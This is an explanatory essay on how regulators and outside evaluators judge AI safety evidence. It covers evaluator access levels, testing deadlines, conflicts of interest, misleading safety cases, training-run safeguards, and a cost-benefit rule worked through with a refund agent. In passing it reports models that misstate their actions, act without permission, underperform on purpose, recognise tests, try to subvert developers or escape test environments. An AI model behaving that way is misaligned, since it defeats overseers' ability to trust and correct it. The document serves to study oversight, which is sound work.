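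When OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it could compare the model with the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model did worse on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue without asking permission. Such a comparison is easy because developers can run the same tests on both versions, but it can't show that the older version was acceptable.

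Numerical limits are hardest to justify for disasters that have never happened. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 sketches of safety cases that a case would ideally end in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that developers had set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no number in its general rule, under which the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The rule lets the company's leaders consider evidence that doesn't fit a formula, but outsiders can't tell in advance what would fail to meet it.

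For the refund agent, a regulator could sensibly use each pass mark for a different purpose. The disclosed address would block the release until the provider fixes the fault and retests. Approval would depend on the numerical limit, and a worse result than the previous version's would trigger an investigation. The staff's error rate would help the regulator judge how customers would fare if it refused approval.

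### Who tests, and with what access

A regulator also needs to know who produced the evidence and how much access they had to the system. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels for outside evaluators. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it.

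| Level | What evaluators get | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters; basic facts about training and safeguards; at least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
| AL2, grey-box | All of AL1, plus the ability to train the model further on their own data, the probabilities it gives to each word, the safety filters' responses, and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do and of how well its safeguards resist attack |
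| AL3, white-box | All of AL2, plus full access to the model's internal activity, the developer's complete test reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days | Whether the model has abilities or faults that questioning doesn't reveal, and whether the developer's own results hold up |

Suppose a model fails to plan a cyberattack. At AL1, evaluators can try other prompts, but they can't tell whether a better one exists. At AL2, they can train the model briefly on similar tasks. If it then succeeds, the first result probably understated what a determined attacker could get from the model. At AL3, they can also look for internal signs that the model is underperforming on purpose.

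Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They match these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code, though they accept that its wording allows other readings. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for leading companies, but they found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access to a closed model.

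Companies worry that deeper access could leak valuable or dangerous information. Word probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and criminals would want any method an evaluator finds for getting around the safety filters. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass information between them. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work through a controlled connection while the model stays on the company's servers, with accounts that expire and a record of every file they open. Some privacy tools that would allow deeper access still need to become more efficient.

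Outside testing also takes staff time and can delay a release. The model may change so much during 20 business days that the results describe an outdated version. Agreed standards and a single contact person would reduce the work but do little about the delay, which matters most when a competitor is about to release a model. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already volunteer for outside tests. This only weakly supports deeper access, since companies have mostly volunteered for short, limited tests.

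An evaluator of the refund agent would need the payment records and permission to trace where the money went. The largest gap in the provider's file is evidence of how the agent treats real customers, which the model's internal activity wouldn't supply.

### Short deadlines and conflicts of interest

Evaluators often get far less than 20 business days. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to assess GPT-6 Astra in five business days, received four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that laws should require outside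 evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

The evaluators also acknowledged that a test can predict little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that results meant much outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. But Mallen also saw fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, said evaluation results were among the best available evidence about model safety.

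Some evaluators have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators with employee-like access. Accenture is also a business partner that promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and neither firm acknowledged this as a possible conflict in its press release. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations with those companies cordial.

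Disclosure lets a regulator treat the findings with more caution, but it doesn't remove the incentive. If the regulator chose the evaluator and charged the provider for the work, the evaluator would depend less on the provider's goodwill but would still need its cooperation to see anything beyond the public product.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out Apollo's terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

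- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers;
- strong tests do not draw out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims look much like steps in a safety case, with an outsider judging the evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Readers of Apollo's reports will therefore need to check what it had to leave out. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

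### How a safety case can mislead

The provider usually writes the safety case and wants approval, so it has a reason to select favorable evidence. For example, the provider of a refund agent might build three simulators and report results only from the one in which the agent made no mistakes. Everything in the file would be true, but a record of every run, including abandoned ones, would reveal the omission.

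Feakins and colleagues discuss two criticisms of safety cases for advanced AI. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that, under British military standards, evaluators can stop testing once they have confirmed one compelling case.

Feakins and colleagues call Bowen's reading questionable, because military practice is to keep reassessing a product until it goes out of service. They have more sympathy for Greenblatt's criticism. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a system, and Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers could end up producing such cases because they focus on the moment of release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its hazards throughout development, and test flights without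 a crash are only part of the evidence. On this view, a safety case should begin before training and influence how the developer builds the system.

They also criticise one published example for attaching evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack without explaining why the evidence supports that claim. The refund provider would make the same mistake if it put its 600 clean runs under the heading "The agent pays the right person" without explaining how the requests in those runs compare with real ones.

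Some researchers want reviewers to read a "risk case" as well, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this method, and that its inventors meant it to replace the safety case. Despite that history, a rival argument could still be useful for AI. An outside evaluator who had to argue against the refund agent might point out that a stranger who knows a customer's surname and postcode could claim a refund by email. The provider's six-step case doesn't cover impersonation, and 600 ordinary emails don't test for it.

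Long arguments can also create false confidence. If a case has ten steps and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% when the doubts are unrelated. Depending on how the doubts are related, it could be as low as 50%. A reader who sees "strong" beside every step could easily overlook how the doubts add up.

### Safety cases before training continues

An agent may also escape its test environment during training, before anyone has decided whether to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models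 become more capable.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal use or public release (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). They recommend setting limits on how often a model may recognise a test before the developer has to stop, and storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), several senior managers should review the case, and each should be able to veto the run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

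Giving the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each a veto is better than relying on one person, but all three work for a company that may lose money from a delay. Mowshowitz would ideally involve the board and technical staff too. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it, which seems right, because the next attempt may get past the safeguard.

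OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

OpenAI's leaders proposed that all developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its published perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them and a regulator would struggle to enforce a limit based on them.

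### When the evidence is insufficient

A regulator who finds the refund provider's file incomplete can refuse approval, restrict the agent's use, approve it for a limited time or require monitoring. Refusal would leave all 20,000 monthly requests with the staff, who would misdirect about 60 payments a month. The regulator could match the decision more closely to the evidence by restricting the agent to the 16,000 customers who log in. Staff would then answer the 4,000 emails and misdirect about 12 payments.

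A time-limited approval might lapse after three months unless the provider supplies the missing evidence, so the regulator wouldn't have to justify withdrawing it. The regulator can add monitoring to any approval, with the alarm level and the response fixed in advance.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Restricting access let the company find these failures before the model reached the public.

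For advanced models, an evaluator's doubts may have no formal consequence. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, claims that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Apollo published a narrower conclusion, that its own results showed little about alignment. Under an OpenAI proposal quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the US government's CAISI would have to test the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but it couldn't approve or block a release. This would keep testing from becoming a licensing system, but it would also leave the decision to the company whenever the evidence was insufficient.

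Where a regulator can decide, it has to weigh the harm of approving a bad system against the loss from refusing a good one. Let $q$ be the probability that the system is bad, $H$ the harm from approving it if it is bad, and $B$ the benefit from approving it if it is good. Approval then has an expected benefit of $(1-q)B$ and an expected harm of $qH$, so it is the better choice if

$$q < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

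Suppose staff misdirect 60 refund payments a month, while a good agent would misdirect 12 and a bad one 200. Approving a good agent would prevent 48 wrong payments a month, and approving a bad one would add 140. The regulator should approve the agent if the probability that it is bad is below $48/188$, or about 26%.

If monitoring lets the regulator detect a bad agent and stop it after one month, while a good one runs for a year, the benefit rises to 576 prevented errors and the harm stays at 140. Approval is then the better choice up to a probability of about 80% that the agent is bad. This depends on reliable monitoring. Staff could trace 1,000 random requests in the first month and stop the agent if they found four or more wrong payments. This would catch the bad agent about 99% of the time and stop the good one less than 1% of the time.

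A trial approval is reasonable for the refund company because it can repay a customer whose money went astray. The same reasoning leads to a much stricter standard when the harm would be severe and irreversible. If approving a bad system would do 1,000 times as much harm as a good one would do good, the regulator should approve only when the probability that the system is bad is below about 0.1%. Monitoring helps much less here, because the first failure may already cause that harm.

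Regulators may face more pressure over mistaken approvals than over mistaken refusals. A customer whose refund went to a stranger can blame the approval, but after a refusal nobody knows which customers the agent would have served better than the staff did. This could make officials too cautious. Companies that judge their own systems have the opposite incentive because they earn money from a release. Kasirzadeh therefore wants ways to hold developers accountable when they wrongly classify a dangerous system as safe.

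A temporary approval can also become hard to withdraw. If the refund company dismisses its staff in the first month and the regulator stops the agent in the third month, customers will be left without refunds. The approval should therefore require the company to keep enough trained people to take over.
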